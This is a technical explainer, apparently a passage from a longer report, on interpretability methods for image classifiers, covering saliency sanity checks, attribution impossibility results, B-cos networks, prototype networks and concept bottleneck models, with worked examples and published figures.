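Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on the network at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. On ImageNet, they randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages. Before this, the network had the right category among its five best guesses 93.9% of the time.

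Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason.

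With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values in the maps became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after several stages, so a viewer could easily have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying the slopes by the pixels tends to preserve the picture's structure, whatever the slopes are.

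In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, which would look convincing to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

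Two later papers question how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. A photograph with one bird in the middle gives any method little else to highlight, whether or not the network is random. When the paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights, but that the outcome depends on how the researcher randomises them.

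These replies make the tests less useful for ranking methods. But guided backpropagation is still unsuitable for an organisation with single-object photographs, because a map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't help anyone find a fault in the trained one. Passing the tests isn't strong evidence that a method works either, since a map of meaningless dots would pass if it changed with the weights.

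### What an attribution leaves open

A hospital might ask whether its X-ray classifier relies on a watermark that one clinic's machine prints on every image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that answering this by checking whether the watermark's pixels have large Shapley values can be no better than guessing.

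The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as a black image or the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone.

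There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy this.

Now suppose the user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in one way or another near the input. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is its chance of correctly ruling it out when it isn't, in each case for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

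sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

An example with one feature shows why. The watermark's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Model A's score is twice the brightness, so it rises from 0 to 1. Model B's score climbs to 1.5 at a brightness of 0.25, then falls to 1 at 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models, yet a slightly brighter watermark would raise A's score and lower B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, because changing the curve away from the input can always make the totals match.

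The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete in this sense. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients always detect sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem also does not rule out learning about a model from SHAP when other knowledge narrows down what the model can be. For instance, if the model is a simple weighted sum, SHAP's attributions recover its behaviour exactly.

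The theorem is about the worst model in a family, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on trained networks, ten for each of three standard image collections. They checked how well each method could tell whether brightening a pixel would raise the score and whether changing it had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image) and LIME were also close to random guessing on images, although these three sometimes did much better on tabular data.

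The image experiments are less damaging than they sound, because people use heat maps to learn about regions such as ears and watermarks, and rarely about single pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model many times. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change faster than its input. The hospital could also remove the watermark from its X-rays and count how many of the model's outputs change, which gives a less general guarantee but answers the hospital's question.

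*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that when features are correlated, equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across them and cover every feature. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so retraining an image classifier could plausibly change its heat maps without changing its accuracy.

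### Whether heat maps help people find mistakes

The practical argument for heat maps is that a doctor who sees the heat in the wrong place will distrust the answer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, studied an automated version of this check. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them there and at two other sites, in the USA and Vietnam, on 303,768 decisions per network. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on a relevant part of the chest.

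Grad-CAM found the right place at most 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for radiologists. More importantly, its heat maps did little to help detect the networks' mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues added a measure of heat-map placement to a detector that flags likely mistakes from a network's own confidence. They scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the measure never raised this score by more than 0.011. For one network, well-placed maps went with correct answers at one hospital and wrong answers at another, so adding the measure made the detector worse when they moved it from one hospital to the other.

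A doctor might notice things in a map that a single number leaves out. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested experts using a classifier that showed them the named properties behind its answer and let them correct those properties. Experts who also saw heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75% for those who didn't. If the maps made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still appear about 9% of the time, and the paper says the sample was too small to settle the matter.

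These studies give hospitals little reason to rely on heat maps as a safety check on individual cases. Developers can make better use of them by looking through many maps for a suspicious pattern and then testing it directly. This approach has exposed faulty anomaly detectors.

### What would have to change

People who want a better result next time need a counterfactual explanation, which is a description of what would have to be different for the system to give another answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant might have needed an income £3,000 higher to be approved.

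For a photograph, the obvious equivalent is the smallest change to the pixels that alters the answer. But a network adds up so many inputs that tiny changes can accumulate into a large one. Suppose the slopes of the score have an average size of 0.01, and software moves every input by one brightness level out of 255, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. As long as the slopes stay roughly constant, the score rises by

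150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

which may be plenty to turn a "dog" into a "cat". No person could see the difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

This explanation is perfectly faithful to the network, because making its 150,528 tiny adjustments would change the answer. But it is useless to the person who asked, because the adjustments have no names.

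Developers can restrict the search to changes that people can see. They can look for the smallest area that alters the classifier's answer when blurred, though a blurred patch is unnatural in much the same way as LIME's grey regions. They can also have an image generator produce a realistic variant, such as the same eye scan with less fluid. The explanation then depends on the generator as well as the classifier, and may miss changes that the classifier would respond to but the generator cannot draw.

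### B-cos networks

The methods described so far are meant to explain networks that weren't designed to be explained. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) changed the network itself so that its heat map records its calculation exactly and people can make sense of it.

An exact explanation is easy to get from a network that replaces negative values with zero. For any single photograph, each unit is either on or off, so the network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. But those weights usually look like noise, so B-cos networks also have to produce weights that resemble the object.

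They do this by changing what a unit computes. Let w be the unit's weights, scaled so that their length is 1, and x its inputs. An ordinary weighted sum w·x equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and w. The cosine is 1 when the inputs form exactly the same pattern as the weights, and 0 when the two have nothing in common. A B-cos unit outputs

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × w·x

where the developer chooses B before training. With B = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. With a larger B, the extra factor shrinks the output whenever the patterns don't match. If x has length 2:

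| Cosine | Output for B = 1 | Output for B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The output cannot exceed the length of x, and it reaches that limit only if the patterns match. Training the network to give the right category a high score pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that category.

The extra factor also makes the network easy to add up. When the cosine is 0.5 and B is 2, the unit acts, for this image, like a weighted sum with all its weights halved. Every layer is therefore a set of weighted sums whose weights depend on its input, and a stack of weighted sums reduces to one. Writing W(x) for the combined weights,

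network output = W(x) x

exactly. Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the category's score with nothing left over. To keep it this way, Böhle and colleagues removed the constants b from the layers. They also gave the network each colour twice, once as it is and once as its negative, because a black pixel would otherwise count as zero and could never contribute.

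The earlier proof about diagonals and stripes assumes the same weights for every image, so it doesn't apply to a B-cos network, whose weights W(x) change from one image to the next.

### Accuracy and localisation

In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues built B-cos versions of many standard networks and tested them on ImageNet. They tested the heat maps by arranging nine photographs of different categories in a 3-by-3 grid and generating a map for one category at a time. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that category's photograph, so a map that spread attribution evenly across the grid would score 11%.

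| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, B-cos | Localisation, integrated gradients on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 76.6% | 93.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 82.3% | 80.2% | 85.3% | 29.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, longer training | 84.1% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 26.8% |
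| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 23.1% |

Accuracy here means the share of images for which the network's first guess was right, a harder test than the five guesses allowed to BagNet. The loss of accuracy is small for the older designs but reaches five percentage points for ConvNeXt, the most modern convolutional design in the table. Other researchers had carefully tuned the training of ordinary ConvNeXt networks, and Böhle and colleagues expect that similar effort would narrow the gap. Until someone does that, an organisation has to accept the lower accuracy. The 2022 versions also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

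Choosing B involves a smaller trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation considerably but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

The localisation scores are impressive, but the test uses only photographs that the network classified correctly and with the most confidence, so it shows little about mistakes. It also counts attribution anywhere in the right photograph as fully correct, so a network that recognised tench by the fingers holding them would do very well. Grad-CAM scored well too, although its maps are much coarser and cover only the last part of the network's calculation.

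The sum works for every unit in the network as well as for the final score, so developers can also see what each unit responds to. In the 2022 work, Böhle and colleagues found units for wheels, faces and eyes, and several that responded mainly to watermarks. Responding to watermarks is the kind of fault the hospital was worried about, and the researchers found it without a separate explanation method.

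The 2023 work extends B-cos networks to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. These transformers need extra numbers to record each patch's position, and the pixel sum leaves out the part of the score that comes from those numbers. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert networks that are already trained, including CLIP, a well-known model that matches images with text. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, were often more accurate, and needed a fraction of the training. This matters for organisations that buy a network and can't afford to build one. *COMIX* (2025) combines B-cos networks with comparisons to training examples, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends B-cos networks to data made up of linked points.

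### Exact for one image only

The contributions in a B-cos heat map add up to the correct output for a given photograph, but they don't predict how the output would change if the photograph changed. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (0.8, 0.6) and inputs (4, 3) has an output of 5, with 3.2 from the first input and 1.8 from the second. The cosine is 1 because the inputs are proportional to the weights. Removing the second input lowers the cosine to 0.8, which also reduces the weight on the first input, so the output falls to 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56 rather than 3.2.

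The same would be true of a B-cos face detector that needs only one visible eye. It might correctly record a contribution of 0.45 from each eye, but hiding either one would leave the score at 0.9.

The map also doesn't show why the weights have the values they do. W(x) comes from many layers of units adjusting their weights to the image, a process no easier for a person to follow than the computation in an ordinary network. A picture of the weights may look like a dog's ear, which is a good sign, but the viewer still has to interpret it, as with BagNet's patches.

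## Image classifiers that compare parts with stored examples

BagNet and B-cos networks show which parts of a photograph raised the score, but the viewer still has to work out what about those parts mattered. ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) also matches parts of a new photograph with parts of stored training photographs, so its explanation might be that this bird's head looks like the head of that red-bellied woodpecker. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, uses ProtoPNet as her main example of a more readable image classifier.

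They developed it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Many species differ only in small details, so people also tell them apart by parts such as the head and wing bars.

### From photograph to vote

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network without its final layer, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 locations holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 activations, depending on the version.
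2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. There are ten for each species, or 2,000 in all. The model calculates the squared distance between every prototype and every location by adding up the squared differences between corresponding numbers.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

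The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d² is the squared distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 10 scores only 0.1. Poor matches therefore add almost nothing.

Suppose a simplified model has two categories, gull and crow, and three prototypes. The photograph has only two locations, each with two activations: (0.9, 0.2) for the head and (0.3, 0.6) for the wing.

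| Prototype | Its activations | Squared distance to head | Squared distance to wing | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull's head | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| Gull's wing | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Crow's head | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.9 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own bird and 0 for the other, "gull" gets 4.6 + 2.4 = 7.0 and "crow" gets 1.9. The explanation is the calculation itself. The head added 4.6 points to the "gull" score because it resembled a stored gull's head, and the wing added 2.4.

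The model searches the whole grid for each prototype, so the gull's head can be anywhere in the photograph. A nearest-neighbour comparison of raw pixels is much more sensitive to the head's position.

### Turning prototypes into training patches

At first the prototypes are only lists of numbers, which training adjusts together with the backbone. Training penalises wrong answers, and it also penalises the model if no location in a photograph is close to a prototype of its own species, or if any location is too close to a prototype of another species. During this stage, each prototype's weights stay fixed at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

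Next, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest list of activations that the backbone computed at any single location in a training photograph of the same species. Software can then display the part of the photograph that the prototype came from. They prove that the replacement can't change a correct answer if it moves the prototypes only slightly and the correct species scored far enough above the others.

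The last stage adjusts only the weights, pushing those that start at −0.5 towards zero. Without this stage, the model would rely more on reasons such as "this is a gull because it doesn't look like a crow", which are less helpful to a reader.

### What an organisation can extract

An organisation can print a sheet of similarity scores for a single photograph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a stored head and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. The sheet also lists scores for the species' other stored examples, and each rival species has a similar sheet.

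The prototypes also give a global explanation. An auditor can look through all 2,000 before anyone uses the model, though this would take a while. Chen and colleagues partly automated the review by listing the training patches closest to each prototype. If the patches came from several species, the prototype usually showed background, and they could remove it.

The third benefit is a link from an output to particular training images, which no heat map provides. This helps an organisation give the ICO's data explanation, because it can name the photographs. A reader of the scoring sheet may also notice if one of them has the wrong label. The link is incomplete, though, because every training photograph helped to set the backbone's weights, including those that supplied no prototype. A hospital would also have to consider whether it may show one patient part of another patient's scan.

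The backbone itself remains opaque. The scoring sheet says that two patches have similar activations but not what the activations respond to.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

The explanation works only if the network's similarity scores match what people see as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found cases where the network scored patches as similar though they looked different to people, and cases where patches that looked similar to people got different scores.

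The first experiment used bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and changed their pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The changes were designed to make a prototype match a different part of the bird. In one example, a stored head matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterwards, with an even higher score. The experiment covered 200 photographs and the five best-matching prototypes for each. The match for at least one of the five moved to a different part of the image in 99.5% of the photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another.

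Somebody has to design such noise, as with any adversarial example. The failure in the second experiment is more worrying because it could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species and saved their training photographs as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. When they compressed the test photographs of the same species, three ProtoPNets were 80–82% accurate. On uncompressed test photographs, accuracy fell to 45–50%, and the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply.

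The networks had learned to treat traces of compression as evidence of the species. The explanations didn't reveal this, because they showed a head next to a similar head. The same could happen at a hospital whose sickest patients all came from the clinic with the unusual camera. The network could match two retinas because of the camera, and the pair would still look convincing. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that although anyone can see that a stomach isn't a head, few people could spot an equally bad match between two medical scans.

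The scoring sheet is still faithful in the sense that the model added those scores, but the reason a person infers from the picture may be false.

As a partial remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species. Accuracy on compressed and uncompressed photographs then differed by less than two percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was at most about two points below that of a normal ProtoPNet. But developers can do this only if they already suspect compression. Another partial remedy, training against deliberate noise, cut the success rate of the first experiment to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

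### Whether the box is in the right place

ProtoPNet's software shows where a match occurred by enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest values. Each location in the grid is mapped to a square 32 pixels wide, but its activations may depend on a much larger area because every layer of the backbone mixes in information from neighbouring locations. The score for a "head" could come partly from the branch behind it. BagNet doesn't have this problem because its network receives only the pixels inside the patch.

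*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised these boxes and proposed drawing them with other heat-map methods. Schlinge and colleagues trace each similarity score back to the pixels with a form of relevance propagation. This may be more accurate, but it makes part of the explanation post-hoc again.

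Sacha and colleagues built a benchmark that measures how much the matches change when someone alters the photograph in places that shouldn't matter. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, give results for several prototype networks. The alterations lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%, and its score for changes in the location of the match was 24, where zero would mean that the highlighted areas had stayed put. (Most of these figures also appear in the row for another network, ProtoTree, so there may be a copying error.)

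ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues' own network, did much better on accuracy, losing 1.7 points with a convolutional backbone and 0.35 with a vision transformer. With the transformer, the location score was still 20.3, even though the strength of the matches hardly changed. They blame this on current methods of displaying prototypes. That is a reasonable defence of their network, but it implies that the box a user sees can be wrong.

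### Whether the explanations help people

In a study of nearly 1,000 people, *HIVE* (Kim et al., 2021) tested explanations from Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The explanations made participants trust the models even when the predictions were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for participants to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to how the study treated prototypes. The study asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and such ratings vary a great deal from person to person. It also sorted the prototypes by category and hid the similarity scores, although many of these networks classify images by weighing these scores across all categories.

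Participants in the study couldn't see the match scores. A user who sees that the best match scored 1.9 rather than 6.5 has a reason for doubt that they lacked, so the study may have underestimated prototype explanations. An organisation that wants staff to catch errors this way would still need to test whether the scores help them. Schlinge and colleagues, who review this kind of evidence, conclude that prototype models aren't yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions. They have published software with 22 measures for comparing such models, 13 of them new. One of their four image collections shows animals against different backgrounds in training and testing, which makes it harder for a prototype of the background to pass as a prototype of the animal.

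### How many matches guarantee the answer

A scoring sheet with 2,000 rows is too long to read, so ProtoPNet normally shows only the strongest matches. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask whether these matches are enough to determine the prediction, and give an example with two kinds of penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photograph A | Score, photograph B |
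|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The model gives photograph A 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, and the strongest match is the royal's beak. In photograph B, the royal's beak is again the strongest match, with the same score, but the totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The explanation "because it has a royal's beak" therefore fits both photographs, although the model classifies A as a royal and B as an emperor.

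An abductive latent explanation is a list of matches chosen so that any photograph for which the list is true must get the same prediction. The simplest way to build one is to add prototypes from the highest score down, so that no unlisted prototype can score higher than the lowest-scoring one on the list. The method then considers the worst case, in which unlisted prototypes that favour a rival category have this maximum score and those that favour the predicted category score zero. It stops adding prototypes when the predicted category would win even in that case.

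For photograph A, listing only the royal's beak allows every other prototype to score up to 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 216 points and royal 120, so the list is too short to guarantee the royal classification. Adding the neck patch, which is evidence for emperor but scores only 3, lowers the limit for the remaining prototypes to 3. Emperor can then get at most 81 points while royal has 95, so these two matches are enough for the guarantee.

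Real models need far more. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven collections and calculated the average number of matches required.

| Collection | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | None in the sample |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 categories | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
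| Birds | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On average, the usual ten matches were enough only for the digits. For birds, a reader would need to check more than 200 pairs of patches to be sure of one answer. Soria and colleagues accept that such an explanation is not readable, but they regard this as a finding about the networks rather than a fault in their method.

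The numbers are probably too pessimistic. The worst case combines scores that may never occur together in a real photograph, and rounding errors in the software sometimes made the limits looser than necessary. A guarantee that covered only realistic photographs might need a much shorter list. Even so, the results are a good reason not to present the top few matches as a complete explanation of a prediction.

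Soria and colleagues also tried using the distances between prototypes. A location close to one prototype can't be close to another that is far from the first, so one distance limits many others. This method needed an average of 671 location-prototype pairs for correctly classified birds, but all 98,000 possible pairs for wrongly classified ones.

Long lists might therefore serve as a warning that a prediction is wrong, which heat-map placement failed to provide on chest X-rays. So far the evidence consists of averages, so it is unclear how well the length of a list would identify individual mistakes. *Beyond L_2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that compare activations by angle or treat a prototype as a spread of values, as many newer designs do.

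### Accuracy against the same backbone

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same backbones and training data. On birds, ProtoPNet was more accurate with two older backbones (with VGG-19, for example, it scored 78.0% against 75.1%) and less accurate with the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. On cars, the difference was at most 3 points. The bird photographs were cropped to boxes that people had drawn around the birds. On uncropped photographs, three individual ProtoPNets were 73–76% accurate. Adding their scores together gave 80.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to read. The opaque network in the comparison reached 84.1%, also without cropping.

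ProtoQuant (2026) leaves an already-trained backbone unchanged and learns a set of typical activation vectors shared by all categories, usually about ten times as many as there are categories. It then learns which vectors count towards each category, using no negative weights. OPAL (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each category five fixed slots and trains the backbone to fill them. The slots compete at every location in the image, which encourages them to respond to different parts.

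| Network | Images | Backbone | Ordinary network | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| ProtoQuant | Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| ProtoQuant | Dogs | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| ProtoQuant | Flowers | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% |
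| OPAL | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| OPAL | Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| OPAL | Dogs | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| OPAL | Flowers | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.6% | 96.1% |

With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant closes the gap on cars and flowers and nearly closes it on birds and dogs. On the more varied photographs of ImageNet, it loses between about half a point and three points depending on the backbone, far less than the 13 points that InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method, lost with ResNet-50.

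OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 combinations of backbone and image collection, and never trailed by more than one percentage point. But the ordinary networks that Carretero and colleagues trained for comparison were weak. One of them identified 84.2% of birds, while an ordinary network with the same type of backbone in the ProtoQuant comparison identified 88.4%, which is also better than OPAL. The OPAL results show that prototypes needn't reduce accuracy under a given training procedure, but not that OPAL matches the best ordinary networks.

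Both designs also weaken the link between prototypes and training data. OPAL's slots are fixed directions rather than copies of training patches, and ProtoQuant's lists end up near the middle of a group of similar patches. The user sees training patches that are close to the prototype, but the prototype doesn't come from any single photograph.

ProtoQuant's best results depend on many prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten for each bird species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training then raised it to 86.1%, so an organisation that wants short explanations should plan for this extra step.

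## Bird identification through named attributes

A prototype network can show that a bird's beak resembles a stored beak, but the viewer has to guess whether the shape or the colour counted. A concept bottleneck model instead scores a photograph for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "black wings", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. The list is the bottleneck because all the information used to predict the species is supposed to pass through it.

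Older systems for recognising faces and animals worked in a similar way, but ordinary neural networks became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with deep networks and tested it on the CUB-200-2011 bird dataset.

### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

The collection's photographs have yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes. Each photograph's labels came from one online worker who was not a bird expert, and the workers often disagreed. For example, one might describe a belly as red and another as reddish-brown.

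Koh and colleagues dealt with this by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. They then dropped any attribute that belonged to fewer than ten of the 200 species, which left 112. As a result, every crow in the training data has the same 112 labels, even if its wings aren't visible in the photograph.

To build the model, they took an ordinary network and gave one of its layers 112 units, one for each concept. The last step is a weighted sum for each species:

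species score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂ + b

Here c₁ might be the score for "curved beak". The inputs to this weighted sum have names, unlike pixels, so a birdwatcher can see how much each attribute added to the total. The network that produces the concept scores is still opaque.

There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training teaches the network to predict concepts from photographs, and separately teaches the weighted sum to predict species from the true concept labels.
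- Sequential training teaches the network first, freezes it, and then teaches the weighted sum using the network's own concept scores.
- Joint training teaches both at once, by minimising the species error plus λ times the concept error.

The developer chooses λ. If it is close to zero, the concept labels hardly matter and the result is an ordinary network. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) summarises the trade-offs. Joint training is often the most accurate, but the concepts can drift from what their names mean. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their names, but its weighted sum is trained only on perfect labels and then has to work with imperfect scores. Sequential training is a compromise between the two.

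### The original results

Koh and colleagues also trained models on 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of a patient's arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists had graded for individual X-rays. The last column below gives the typical error in the severity grade (the root mean square error).

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts | Knees: typical error |
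|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its 9.3% comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's activations. An organisation that knows which concepts it wants therefore gets better results by training the network on them than by probing for them later.

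Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, using concepts reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the newer ordinary network in the ProtoQuant comparison made fewer mistakes on birds.

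The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. They attribute this to several species sharing each concept, so the network sees "black wings" against several backgrounds. An error rate of about half is still poor, and they warn that another list of concepts might not help at all.

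### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of the design is that a person can change a concept score and see what happens to the answer. Suppose a simplified model separates ravens from crows by size:

raven score − crow score = 4 × large − 2

If the score for "large" is 0.3, the difference is −0.8 and the model predicts crow. If a birdwatcher sees that the bird is large and sets the score to 1, the difference becomes 2 and the model predicts raven.

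This gives the user a "what if" explanation that the model would have chosen raven if the score for "large" had been above 0.5. Unlike the pixel changes in an adversarial example, this change has a name, and the user can check it by looking at the bird. Similarly, a radiologist who notices that an apparent bone spur is only a flaw in the image could set the score for "bone spur" to zero and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

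The explanation describes the model, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Lowering the model's swelling score might lower the grade it predicts, but reducing the patient's swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

The researchers tested corrections by replacing concept scores with the true labels instead of asking people to intervene. In the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only for parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several of these groups.

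Both tests probably make corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. They assume that the person making the corrections is never wrong. The "true" label for a bird is the majority label for its species, so it partly reveals the species. In the knee data, radiologists had graded most of the findings only in patients who showed signs of arthritis at some point, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so a "true" zero is also a hint that the grade is low.

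Correcting an accurate model's concepts did not always improve its predictions. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for the knees with λ = 0.01, corrections made its predictions slightly worse. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts were right, because its final step had been trained on true concept labels. An organisation that wants staff to correct a model has to test directly whether corrections improve its predictions.

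### Concept embedding models

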